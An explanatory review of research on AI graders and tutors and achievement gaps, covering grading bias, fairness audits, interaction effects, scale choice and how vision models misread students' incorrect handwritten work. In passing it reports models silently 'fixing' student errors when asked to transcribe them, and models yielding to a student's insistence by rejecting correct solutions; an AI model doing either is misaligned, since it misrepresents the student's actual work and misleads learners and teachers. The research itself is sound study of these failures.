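*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) reports the bias and mean absolute error of three inexpensive models that graded 3,041 answers by 79 computer-science students at a Spanish university on a scale from 0 to 10. Qwen graded generously, with a bias of +1.28 marks. Gemini's bias was only +0.06, but its mean absolute error was 1.22, so large errors in both directions were canceling out. A model that graded weak students too generously and strong students too harshly could also have a bias near zero, so a school that cares about the achievement gap needs to know the bias at each proficiency level.

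The study also compared the comments by level, using the teacher's grade for each answer. Across all answers, 15% of the teachers' comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5 to 7% of the models'. Among answers graded 0 to 2, the teachers' share rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed between 5 and 7%. The models also praised about half of these very weak answers, more than twice as often as the teachers did. The overall average therefore understated how much less often the models pointed out misconceptions to the students who most needed it.

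The size of that result is less certain than its direction. Zhao, Jiao and Xu identified misconceptions by searching for words such as "incorrect," and the teachers' comments were more than twice as long as the models', which left more room for such words. Sorting answers by the teacher's grade is also slightly circular, because a teacher who notices a misconception will usually lower the grade, so the lowest band will contain many answers in which the teacher noticed one. Sorting by a second teacher's grades would have been fairer.

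### Which students count as struggling

Evaluators can group students by the work itself, by earlier scores or by a label, and the same student can fall into different groups depending on the method.

Sorting by errors in the work needs no information about the student, so researchers can do it with anonymous data. The exam data behind *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, for instance, have no names, student identifiers or demographic details, which protects the students but makes it impossible to follow one of them from question to question. However, errors are an imperfect sign that a student is struggling. Strong students make slips, and a weak student may get the right answer by luck or by copying. Errors also depend on the difficulty of the problem, so a strong student who takes on hard problems may look weaker than a struggling student who sticks to easy ones.

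Trials almost always measure proficiency by earlier test scores, which describe the student rather than a single answer. But these scores can be out of date, and a single test is only a rough guide. Total scores also hide differences within a subject. A student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators may be excellent at geometry, but a total mathematics score would put her in the middle of the class for both.

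A researcher can easily add a label such as "low achiever" or "English learner" to a prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and attribute any difference in the model's responses to the label. But this tests how the model responds to a description of a student, which may be quite different from how it responds to the work of a student who fits that description.

*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr et al., 2026) used labels to audit five models as tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry. One of the five, LLaMA-3.1-8B, also played the student in every conversation, with the same instructions and level of ability. The tutor was told one fact about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income, such as "Grade 9 female student." Each question produced a pair of conversations set up identically except for that fact. Another model then judged, turn by turn, whether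 the tutor had recognized the student's mistake, withheld the answer, broken the problem into steps, suggested what to do next and corrected the student in a suitable tone.

For each pair, they subtracted one conversation's score from the other's and ranked the differences by size. They then compared the total rank of the differences in one group's favor (W+) with the total in the other's (W−):

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

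The result, r, runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means neither group came out ahead. A value of 0.10 in either direction counted as large enough to matter. The biggest gaps were in physics. When the tutor was told the student's first language, r averaged 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, ignoring direction. Gaps for gender and income were smaller. More capable models were not fairer, and a model with extra training as a tutor treated students more evenly on some measures and less evenly on others.

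The formula behind these figures measures how consistently one group comes out ahead, so a tutor that treats the groups differently in only ten conversations out of 500, but always in the same group's favor, would score 1. It also averages differences without regard to direction, so chance differences add up instead of canceling, and even a perfectly fair tutor would score above 0. Because the simulated student's ability never changed, the audit cannot show whether these tutors serve struggling students worse. That would require repeating the audit with simulated students of different abilities or, better, with real ones.

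Other audits compare groups defined by something other than proficiency. *HALF* (2025) measures how the difficulty of the questions that models select varies with gender and ethnicity, using one figure for the size of the difference and another for its direction. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that the testing company ETS found ChatGPT graded Asian American students' essays 1.1 points lower than human graders did on a six-point scale, and other groups' essays 0.9 points lower. ChatGPT was harsher on all the groups, so the disparity between them is 0.2 points. Differences in proficiency might explain it. If ChatGPT marks down good essays more than poor ones, a group that writes better essays on average will lose more points, even if the model has no information about who wrote them.

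### The interaction effect

Accuracy describes the tool, and the achievement gap is about students. To measure a tool's effect on the gap, researchers run a randomized trial and fit an equation like this one:

score = a + b × tool + c × baseline + d × (tool × baseline)

Here "tool" is 1 for students who were offered the tutor and 0 for the rest, and "baseline" is the baseline score, in standard deviations above or below the average. *a* is the expected final score of an average student without the tutor, and *b* is what the tutor adds for that student. *c* reflects the tendency of students who did well before to do well again. *d*, the interaction effect, is how much the tutor's benefit changes for each standard deviation of baseline score.

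For a student whose baseline is *x* SD above average, the benefit is b + d × x. Suppose the school's struggling students started 1 SD below average and gained 3 marks, while its strong students started 1 SD above average and gained 6. If 1 SD is 12 marks, these gains are 0.25 SD and 0.5 SD, so b = 0.375 and d = 0.125. The gap between two students grows by *d* times the distance between their baselines, which here is 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 SD, or 3 marks. The gap widens if *d* is positive and narrows if it is negative.

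The sign of *d* is not enough to determine whether anyone was harmed. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.15, the strong students gain 0.25 SD and the struggling students lose 0.05 SD. The gap widens by 0.30 SD, not much more than before, but the tutor has now left the struggling students worse off, and the leveling-down objection is no longer a defense of the tutor. A report on a trial should therefore give the gains of both groups as well as *d*.

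The equation also assumes that the benefit rises or falls in a straight line. A tutor that helps average students most and does little for very weak or very strong students could have a *d* of about zero. Comparing the bottom, middle and top thirds of the class would reveal this.

*d* also depends on what the students would have had instead. Joyce compares this to testing a painkiller, which will seem more effective against a placebo than against aspirin. If struggling students usually get poor teaching, a tutor may look very good for them, but it may look useless in a school that already gives them a human tutor twice a week. *d* also can't be used on its own to identify the cause of a difference. Because it covers everyone who was offered the tutor, it will be positive whether weak students got worse hints or never logged in.

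### How the scale can reverse the verdict

Suppose that over a year with the tutor, a struggling student goes from 40 marks to 50 and a strong student from 70 to 84. The gap between them has grown from 30 marks to 34. But the struggling student has improved by 25% and the strong one by 20%, so relative to their marks, the gap has narrowed, with the ratio between them falling from 1.75 to 1.68.

Whether the gap widened depends on how it is measured. If the standard deviation of marks in the year group grew from 15 to 18 over the same period, the gap fell from 2 SD to 1.9 SD, even though it grew in marks. With a pass mark of 50, the gap in passes closed, because only the strong student passed before and both pass now. With a pass mark of 80, a gap opened, because neither passed before and only the strong student does now.

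Nobody knows whether going from 40 to 50 marks takes as much learning as going from 70 to 80. Test scores reliably rank students, but they don't show how far apart the students are in what they have learned. Bond and Lang (2012) point out that researchers usually treat every point as worth the same anyway. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), they applied different scales, all of which kept the students in the same order, to American children's reading scores from two large surveys. In one survey, plausible changes of scale turned a growing gap between Black and white children into a shrinking one. In the other, such changes removed much of the gap's growth in the early school years. When Bond and Lang allowed any scale that kept the order, the same scores were consistent with both a small gap that shrank and a gap that started at zero and grew.

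Some findings hold on any scale that keeps the scores in order. If the struggling student had dropped from 40 to 35 while the strong one rose from 70 to 84, the gap would have widened on all such scales. So evidence that a tool harms weak students and helps strong ones is more robust than evidence that it helps both but helps one group more. Many claims about AI tutors and achievement gaps are of the second kind.

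For those claims, researchers can at least choose a scale before they see the results and check whether the conclusion changes on another. Penney (2017) proposed a way of standardizing scores that gives the same result under any order-preserving change of scale. Researchers can also value each score by what it leads to later, such as earnings or finishing college. This measures something people care about, but it takes years and makes the gap depend on the job market as well as on what students know.

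### When a subgroup result misleads

Some tests are too easy or too hard to measure what students have gained. A student who starts at 96 out of 100 can add at most 4 marks, however much he learns. This ceiling effect makes the gap between weak and strong students look as though it is narrowing. A floor effect hides the gains of weak students, which makes the gap look as though it is widening. For example, a student might learn over a term what a denominator is and how to tell which of two fractions is bigger. If every question on the test asks her to add fractions with different denominators, she may still score zero, and the tutor will seem to have done nothing for her. Trials that compare weak and strong students need questions well below and well above the level of the class.

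Students who score low because of a bad day tend to recover by the next test, an effect called regression to the mean. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, students' second scores will be, on average, about 80% as far from the class average as their first. In a class with an average of 60, a bottom group that averaged 45 would get about 48 on the second test, and a top group that averaged 75 would get about 72. The gap would fall from 30 marks to 24 without any teaching, and a school that introduced an AI tutor between the two tests could easily credit the tutor with the change.

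A randomized comparison group solves most of this problem, but chance still affects baseline scores, so some students are sorted into the wrong group. This makes the groups look more alike than they are. If chance accounts for a fifth of the variation in baseline scores, the estimate of *d* will be about a fifth too small, whether the tutor widens the gap or narrows it.

Comparing subgroups also takes far more students than measuring an average effect. In a trial of 400 students, half of whom get the tutor, the margin of error on the average effect is about 0.2 SD either way, without adjusting for baseline scores. If the researchers compare the tutor's effect on the weaker and stronger halves of the students, the margin doubles to about 0.4 SD, and they would need 1,600 students to bring it back to 0.2. The school's tutor widened the gap by 0.25 SD, which a trial of 400 students would usually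 miss. When a trial finds no significant difference between weak and strong students, it was often just too small to detect one.

Researchers who make many comparisons are likely to find some differences that arise by chance. If a tool affects 20 subgroups equally, testing each at the usual 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues record a fairness violation when the 95% range for a gap excludes zero. They compared five tutors across three subjects, four characteristics and nine measures, which makes at least 540 gaps, so about 27 would probably have counted as violations even if every tutor had been fair. Their broad patterns, such as larger gaps for language than for gender, are therefore more reliable than any single result.

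Their minimum of 15 pairs of conversations per comparison is also low, though most of their comparisons had far more. If each pair were a coin toss, one side or the other would win at least 11 of the 15 about one time in eight. The safest approach is to name the few subgroups of interest before the trial starts. In a study of achievement gaps, these should include students with low baseline scores.

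### Performance with the tool switched on

Scores that students earn with an AI tool measure what the student and the tool can do together, and the better the tool gets, the less those scores depend on the student. Suppose a struggling student would get 40 on an essay by herself and a strong student would get 80. If both hand in a chatbot's essay worth 90, the gap in their grades disappears, but in an exam without the chatbot, she gets 38 and he gets 80. The high-school mathematics trial is an example with real students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice results and lowered exam results.

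Other measures do not capture learning either. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Both ran on GPT-4 and commented on code that had failed a test. The newer tutor, from 2025, also chose a likely misconception from a list written by the instructors and addressed it in its comment. Another model rated the comments on eight features of good teaching, and the two tutors scored similarly. The older one identified the student's mistake in 94% of cases and the newer one in 98%. Both scored 100% for tone, a ceiling effect in a measure of teaching.

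The tutors differed much more in how often students acted on their comments. Niousha and colleagues checked each sentence of a comment against the student's next attempt. Depending on the assignment, students acted on 64 to 74% of the older tutor's sentences and 81 to 86% of the newer one's, though the two tutors had different students in different years. This measure can identify tools whose good advice students ignore, and it would be more useful if researchers applied it separately to struggling and strong students. But it only shows that students can use a hint. Finding out whether they can write the next program without one requires a test with the tutor switched off, preferably some weeks later.

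Letting students use a chatbot during a test is a poor way to measure the gap in fractions, because teachers will see what a student doesn't know only when the chatbot makes a mistake. Some people will object that schools should measure what students can do with AI, since adults use it at work. That is reasonable for some skills, and a course that teaches students to work with a chatbot should test them with one.

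## How well models read the work of struggling students

The argument that AI tutoring could widen achievement gaps begins with the claim that AI models handle weak students' work less well than strong students' work. Lucy and colleagues tested this claim on *DrawEduMath*, a collection of 2,030 images of students' handwritten answers to mathematics problems, which Baral, Lucy and colleagues (2025) had released the year before. The images come from ASSISTments, an online platform where American students practice mathematics. Each shows a problem on the left and one student's answer on the right, either drawn on a screen or photographed from paper.

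Teachers described every student answer in words and wrote 11,661 questions about the answers, with the correct replies. Two language models turned the teachers' descriptions into another 44,362 questions. Nearly four-fifths of the questions are only about what is on the page, such as how many triangles the student drew. About one in twelve is about whether the work is right or what is wrong with it. The rest are about how the student made the picture, such as what kind of paper they used.

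Lucy and colleagues put the questions to 11 vision-language models released in 2025. Three models voted on whether each reply agreed with the teacher's. Two of these judges were also among the 11 models tested, which is not ideal, but favoritism would distort the comparison between correct and incorrect student work only if it differed between the two. The researchers sorted the images using the teachers' answers to a question asked about every image, "What errors does the student make in their response?"

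### Nine squares of red paint

In one problem, students drew squares to represent cups of red paint. The correct number was 9, but one student drew 12. When researchers asked a model how many squares she had drawn, it answered 9. The model may have based its answer on the problem, which is on the same image as her drawing. It probably didn't miscount, since 12 squares are hardly more difficult to count than 9. A teacher who read only the model's description would conclude that she had understood the problem, and an AI tutor working from that description would find nothing to correct.

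To measure how much worse the models did on wrong work, Lucy and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's accuracy on the questions about what is on the page:

accuracy = a + b × (1 if the work has no errors, 0 if it has) + problem

The last term is a separate number for each of the 188 problems, so *b* compares a model's accuracy on students' right and wrong answers to the same problem. It was positive for all 11 models, at 0.059 for GPT-5, 0.061 for o4-mini, 0.101 for Llama 4 Scout and between 0.082 and 0.094 for the other eight. So GPT-5 was right about 6 percentage points more often when the student had made no mistake, and Llama 4 Scout about 10 points more often.

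The gap between a student who gets 60% of her answers wrong and one who gets 10% wrong would be half as large, about 3 points for GPT-5 and 5 points for Llama 4 Scout.

Some of the gap may come from the questions. Teachers wrote one set for each problem, probably with a normal solution in mind, and applied it to every student's answer. One question asks how many dots the student put in her array, a grid of rows and columns. Correct solutions had 12 dots, but one student had drawn no array, so the only accurate reply was to point that out. A model again gave a reply that fitted the correct solutions. Better questions might have produced a smaller gap, though a teacher using the software with a whole class would probably ask the same questions about every student.

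Lucy and colleagues counted how often four of the models, when they gave a wrong answer about a student's incorrect work, gave one that matched what most correct solutions to that problem showed. The share was between 29% and 35%, which leaves about two-thirds of the misreadings unexplained. They also had no estimate of how many matches would occur by chance. If a question has only two plausible answers, a model that picks the wrong one will often match the correct solutions without having been influenced by them.

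### Messy handwriting

Students who make mistakes might also write less neatly or take worse photographs. To test whether this explained the gap, Lucy redrew 336 of the images with a digital pen on a clean background, keeping the student's layout. The sample had one right and one wrong answer to each of 168 problems. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and its last column repeats the share of wrong replies that fitted a correct solution.

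| Model | Gap, all images, same problem | Gap, 336 original images | Gap, 336 redrawn images | Wrong replies that fitted a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31% |

All four models still did worse on the redrawn pages that showed incorrect work. This gap shrank for three models and grew slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with only 168 images of each kind, changes of this size could be due to chance. The gap remained even though the redrawn pages were clearer than most students could have made them, because Lucy consulted the teacher's description when a drawing was ambiguous.

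Redrawing generally raised accuracy on both correct and incorrect work. A student who photographs a smudged page will therefore get a less accurate reading than one who writes on a tablet. This disadvantage depends on what equipment a school can afford, and it would add to any gap between strong and weak students.

### Judging whether the work is right

The models scored lowest on questions about whether the work was correct. A model might fail these because it misreads the page, or because it reads the page correctly but doesn't recognize the mistake. To separate these causes, Lucy and colleagues gave the models the teacher's written description along with the image, leaving out 262 images whose descriptions revealed whether the work was correct. Scores rose but stayed below the same models' scores on other kinds of question without any description. So the models often misjudged the work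 even when they had an accurate account of it. Letting a model write its own description first helped almost as much as giving it the teacher's.

Studies of grading also disagree about whether models have more trouble reading handwriting or reasoning about the answers. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) tested models on two courses and found that misread handwriting caused most of their disagreements with human graders. But on one question, misreading accounted for 73% of GPT-5-mini's disagreements and only 24% of GPT-5.1's, so the main difficulty seems to depend on the model. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), models that solved more problems themselves made smaller errors when they graded imperfect handwritten answers, which suggests that reasoning mattered more there.

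All the models in the physics study graded perfect answers almost exactly as people did but were much less accurate on imperfect ones. This gap resembles the one in *DrawEduMath*, but it probably overstates the problem, because grading an imperfect answer requires a decision about partial credit, on which human graders also differ.

Some of the *DrawEduMath* questions about correctness can be answered yes or no, such as whether the student put the decimal point in the right place. In 59% of these 2,274 questions, the student had got that part right, so a program that always said the student was right would have scored 59%. Several models scored close to 50%, which is what random guessing would give.

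Some models reported mistakes that weren't there and others missed real ones, and the tendency could change from one version of a developer's model to the next. A school that finds its software lenient therefore can't assume the same adjustment will work after the model is updated.

### Silent corrections

Lucy and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because developers train models mostly on correct mathematics and compete on tests that reward correct solutions. There are also many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so a correct solution is the safest guess about what a student wrote. *Unpacking Multimodal Error Analysis in Handwritten Math* (2026) similarly contrasts the "examinee perspective" of current models, which produce right answers, with a teacher's work of diagnosing wrong ones.

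If this is the cause, models should also correct mistakes when asked only to copy a student's work, and they sometimes do. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini transcribe a calculus quiz three times. The student had written 3 + 2 = 6, and the third transcription had the right sum. The model didn't make this correction again on that quiz after they told it not to correct anything, but they found that such an instruction doesn't prevent every correction.

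*When VLMs 'Fix' Students* (Seong, Liermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully 15 models transcribed handwritten solutions that contained deliberate mistakes. The usual measures of transcription compare the symbols in the copy with those in the original, so a model that corrects the one wrong digit in a ten-line solution still scores almost perfectly, even though it has removed the mistake the teacher needed to see. When Seong and colleagues used a score that takes off marks for each correction, the ranking changed substantially. GPT-4o lost many marks because it corrected so much, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most faithful.

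A count of corrections can include some that happen by chance, because a badly written 5 can look like a 3 whether or not the sum is right. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026), in *DiploMat*, designed an experiment to deal with this. They assembled false sums, such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the true product is 333), from recordings of people's pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits each image contained. They asked models to copy the sums and counted how often the copy contained the true result. They also measured how often each model mistook each digit for every other one when the arithmetic couldn't help, and used this to calculate how many corrections ordinary misreading would produce.

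Ten open models, which anyone can download and run, made 431 corrections in the main test, when about 42 would be expected from their misreadings alone. For nine of the ten, the excess was too large to be chance. The models corrected between 0.9% and 8.0% of the false sums. Four older programs that only recognize handwriting and have no general language training corrected 3 out of 1,600.

The models sometimes read a handwritten digit correctly when asked for it alone, but changed it when they had to write out the whole equation. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama gave the models the same false sums as typed text, the models corrected at most 0.7%. This suggests that a model's knowledge of arithmetic can override what is written when it has to turn a picture into an equation, and that the models have no general habit of correcting sums.

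Kawakatsu and Ishiyama trained three models on 3,000 true and false sums mixed with other handwritten mathematics. The share of false sums that the models corrected instead of copying as written fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, and the models also copied true sums more accurately. These results fit the explanation that the models had seen too little wrong mathematics in training, but only partly prove it. The improvement was too uncertain to meet the researchers' own standard for having fixed the problem, and it extended to mistakes in a part of the sum that the training hadn't covered in only one of the three models.

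The simplest remedy is to tell the model to copy exactly what is written, even if it is wrong. This reduced corrections in all ten open models, but six still corrected errors far more often than their misreadings would explain. Showing the models one symbol at a time reduced corrections more, but they then misread many more of the correct sums, because they also use the surrounding arithmetic to make out unclear digits.

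When a model corrects mistakes as it transcribes, the corrections fall mostly on students who make many mistakes. The highest rate in the main test was 8% of wrong answers. At that rate, a model would hide 48 mistakes in 1,000 answers by a student who gets 60% wrong, and the transcription would not show the changes.

Sums on a clean background are easier to read than homework. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama ran the open models on 232 handwritten solutions, many of them photographed, that each contained one wrong number. The models wrote the correct value instead of the wrong one in 7% to 32% of their readings. To check whether these were ordinary misreadings, the researchers picked another value equally far from the one on the page, and the models wrote it only 3 times in nearly 7,000 readings. The mistakes in these solutions were also deliberate rather than students' own.

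### Spelling and reading aloud

Models can also correct mistakes in ordinary writing when they transcribe it. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, changed the spelling in images of documents and asked models to transcribe them. Telling two small models not to fix anything cut the extra errors caused by the changed spellings by roughly 30% to 50%. A seven-year-old's misspellings show which sounds she can already match to letters, and a transcription that corrects them would lose that information.

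Software that listens to children read aloud could fail in the same way. Speech recognizers use the surrounding words as well as the sound to work out what a speaker said. If a child reads "the farmer rode his house," a recognizer may write "horse" because it fits the context, which would hide the misreading. Weak readers misread more words, so more of their mistakes could go unnoticed. A recognizer might also make the opposite error and count a slow, halting reader's correct words as wrong.

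The handwriting results don't show how often either failure happens. Measuring that would require recordings in which a person has marked every misread word, with the recognizer's error rates reported separately for fluent and weak readers.

### Predicting the next mistake

A good tutor reads an answer partly to guess what the student will do next. A student who adds numerators and denominators, and so writes 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3, will probably write 2/7 for 1/3 + 1/4. A tutor who knows this can choose an exercise that exposes the mistaken rule.

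In *MALRULELIB*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 such faulty rules, including hers, into small programs that produce the wrong answers a student would give. They showed nine open models one worked mistake and asked them to predict the same student's answer to a differently worded problem. For example, a student works out the square root of 8² + 5² as 8 + 5 = 13. Asked for the straight-line distance to a point 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, she would use the same rule and answer 11, although the true distance is about 8.5. The models solved 66% of the problems correctly themselves but predicted only 40% of the students' wrong answers.

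To predict a student's answer, a model has to identify the faulty rule and then apply it, so a lower score is no surprise. The models had trouble applying a faulty rule even when the researchers told them what it was. Given the rule, the three largest models predicted 47.5% of the answers, no better than the 49.3% they predicted when they had to work it out themselves. This result further supports the idea that training on correct mathematics is part of the problem. Showing the models the student's intermediate steps raised scores by 3 to 15 points, so a tutor that sees a student's working has an advantage over one that sees only the final answer.

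*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real students, also from ASSISTments. The data cover 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students and include the full text of the questions and what the students wrote. One question asks how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes 3/4 of a cup. The answer is 12, but one student wrote 27, presumably by multiplying by 3/4 instead of dividing by it, and then forgetting to divide by the 4. Older ASSISTments data would record only that the student got the question wrong.

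Worden and colleagues asked four open models to predict whether a student would get a question right. Always predicting "right" would have been correct 51.3% of the time, and the best model did only about five percentage points better. Llama-3.3-70B predicted success for about 85% of the answers that turned out right and 87% of those that turned out wrong, so its predictions were no help in identifying who was going to struggle.

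This test measures forecasting, and a model can describe a page of a student's work accurately without being able to predict the next one. All four models were open models with no special training for the task, and stronger models may do better. But a tutor that used such forecasts to choose exercises would keep giving a struggling student work that was too hard for her.

### Models released in 2026

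The gap in *DrawEduMath* narrowed slowly during 2025. It fell from 8.7 points with GPT-4.1 to 5.9 with GPT-5 for OpenAI's models, from 9.2 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 8.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic's, and from 9.4 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 8.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google's. These results don't include any models released after 2025.

On typed work, the strongest models have largely overcome this difficulty. As late as 2024, according to Lucy and colleagues, Daheim and colleagues found that language models were worse at checking students' incorrect solutions than their correct ones. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 current models on engineering solutions about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Each solution had one inserted mistake, and the models both noticed it and named the right step in 90% to 100%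 of cases.

Apostolakis and colleagues call this an upper bound. The solutions were typed and neatly numbered, with no more than one mistake each. Each type of error nearly always appeared in the same step, so its position was partly guessable. Students' real work is often handwritten, with skipped steps and several mistakes that affect one another.

New models still read handwritten work less accurately when it is wrong than when it is right. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested three commercial models from late 2026 on their false sums. Claude Opus 5.5 copied 94.3% of the true sums exactly but only 83.4% of the false ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol copied 94.1% and 86.1%. These gaps of 11 and 8 points are about as large as those in *DrawEduMath*, but the results aren't directly comparable because models in that study answered teachers' questions instead of copying sums.

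Silent corrections account for only a small part of these gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected 1.2% of the false sums and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.1%, while GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, corrected 3.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol misread so few digits overall that its 10 corrections, against 3 expected, could have been chance. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because correct arithmetic helps a model identify an unclear digit, while a false sum does not. If so, models would read a student's work more accurately when her sums are right, even if her handwriting is no clearer.

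Comparisons with human graders may understate how good the newest models are. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examined the largest disagreements between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the human graders, and found several in which the model was right and the person had made a clerical error. Students had reported errors that lowered their marks but not errors that raised them, so the latter stayed in the records. The paper does not report results separately for correct and incorrect work, so it doesn't show whether the model graded weak students' work as well as strong students' work.

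A harder task is to find a misunderstanding behind a right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes gets the right answer by a method that fails on almost every other fraction. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash caught 83.6% of these misconceptions and accepted 94% of the sound explanations. Llama models caught about as many but rejected between a third and nearly half of the sound explanations.

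Even a modest rate of false alarms is a serious problem, because hidden misconceptions are rare. The test set in a follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), had 61 right answers with a misconception behind them and 2,221 with sound reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70.5% of the misconceptions, or 43 students, and asked for clarification from some of the others. It also wrongly attributed a misconception to 8.9% of the students who had reasoned soundly, about 198 students. So more than four out of five students it flagged had understood the material. A teacher could check each flagged student in a few minutes, but an AI tutor working alone would correct students who were right.

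Strong students can dismiss a mistaken correction more easily than struggling ones, who are used to being wrong. Apostolakis and colleagues tested how models respond when a student doubts her own correct work. They gave the models correct solutions with a message in which the student insisted that her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagreed with her, and asked where she had gone wrong. On problems the models had solved themselves, the share of correct solutions they rejected ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The average was 12.4% for the ten commercial models and 34.6% for the three open ones.

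The student's message was extreme, and a human tutor who heard that the answer key disagreed might also have second thoughts. The test had no version in which she asked neutrally, so some of the rejections may have had nothing to do with her insistence. But the models differed far more in how often they rejected correct work than in how well they found mistakes. If the reliable models are the ones that cost money, students at schools that can't pay for them will more often hear that their correct work is wrong.

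### From wrong answers to weak students

Lucy and colleagues sorted individual answers rather than students. Their preprint described the affected work as coming from students "who require more pedagogical help," while the version published at a 2026 workshop says that they "may require" it. The softer wording is justified because strong students also make mistakes. A stricter test would sort students by their earlier scores and measure how accurately a model reads all of each student's work.

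The images also come from one platform and are all in English. Lucy and colleagues estimate that 85% are from schools that receive federal money to support low-income students, so the gap appears among students at those schools and is not simply a difference between rich and poor schools. The size of the gap is unknown for students writing in Spanish or Arabic, and for essays instead of mathematics. In 2026, researchers have tested current models on typed solutions, assembled sums and university exams, but an AI tutor in a primary school has to read children's handwritten work, including crossings-out.

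## How feedback changes with what a model is told about the student

A teacher who asks an AI tool to comment on an essay can add details about the writer, such as that she is an English learner or has poor grades. A learning platform that holds student records could add these details automatically. Optimists hope the tool will then give her help that suits her, but it might instead give her less demanding help than her essay calls for.

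### One essay, several descriptions

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, tested how information about a student changes a model's feedback, using 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like landform on Mars is natural. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3, acted as a middle-school English teacher and commented on particular passages to help the student revise. The models received each essay both without information about the writer and with one added sentence, such as "The student does not meet academic standards in this class." The essay stayed the same, so consistent differences in the comments came from the added sentence.

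Tan and colleagues found these differences by comparing vocabulary. If "spelling" makes up 20 of every 1,000 words in comments for students labeled weak and 10 of every 1,000 for students labeled strong, its odds are 20/980 and 10/990, a ratio of about 2. They took the logarithm of this ratio for every word, adjusted it so that rare words could not produce extreme values, and divided it by its standard error to check that chance could not easily explain it. After dropping words about the essay topics, they kept the 20 strongest words that had passed this check with more than one model as the marked words for each label. They then calculated the share of marked words in each set of comments, ignoring topic words and very common words.

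| Added description | Some of the marked words | Share with no description | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not meet academic standards | should, spelling, correct, unclear | 10.6% | +2.4 points (up 22%) |
| Exceeds academic standards | the same words | 10.6% | −4.3 points (down 40%) |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | 4.9% | +3.8 points (up 78%) |
| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | +3.3 points (up 102%) |
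| Unmotivated | let's, great, love, interesting | 5.8% | +4.3 points (up 74%) |

The increase for English learners is partly a result of the method. Tan and colleagues chose those 20 words because they were more common in comments for English learners than in comments written without a label, so their share was bound to rise. The achievement figures are more informative because the researchers chose the words for achievement by comparing comments for students labeled weak and strong, without using the unlabeled comments. The unlabeled comments were closer to those for weak students, and calling a student strong changed the feedback almost twice as much as calling a student weak.

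GPT-4o wrote to a student described as weak, "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'. It should be 'looked'." The larger Llama model wrote to a student described as strong, "Consider expanding on this thought to address potential counterarguments." Tan and colleagues picked these comments to illustrate the marked words, so most pairs would probably contrast less sharply. The marked words for weak students also include "explain," "provide" and "support," so their comments dealt with the argument as well as the spelling. Much of the difference was in tone, with "should" and "avoid" for weak students and "consider" and "strengthen" for strong ones.

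When students were labeled as English learners, what the comments were about changed more clearly. The words "evidence," "argument," "claim" and "reasoning" all became less common. A typical comment from GPT-4o began, "Remember to capitalize 'I' when you use it to refer to yourself." Without the label, its comments were more likely to be about adding examples or evidence to strengthen a claim.

The labels often had about ten times as much effect on the marked words as the essay's actual score or the student's real characteristics. When Tan and colleagues replaced the labels with names common among particular racial groups, the effect was much smaller, and some of the same wording appeared, but less consistently.

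### When simpler feedback is good teaching

Tan and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes instead of good teaching practice and limit what some students can achieve. They have good evidence that the labels changed the comments, but no evidence that students learned less as a result, because no student read the comments.

A label can be useful information. A year of low grades is evidence about a writer that a single essay can't provide, and the prompt instructed the models to write comments that would best address the student's needs, so they had reason to use the label. Any eighth-grader can change "loooked" to "looked," but advice to consider expanding on a thought helps only a student who knows how to do it. A struggling writer may also take "consider" to mean that the change is optional. Schools classify students as English learners so that they will get help with English,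 so some extra comments about verbs fit the label's purpose.

But suppose her letter to the principal gives only one reason for compulsory service and misspells six words. If the comments cover only the spelling, she will hand in a correctly spelled letter that still gives one reason. If that happens with every essay, the feedback will never teach her to build an argument, and her grades will stay low, which will seem to confirm the label.

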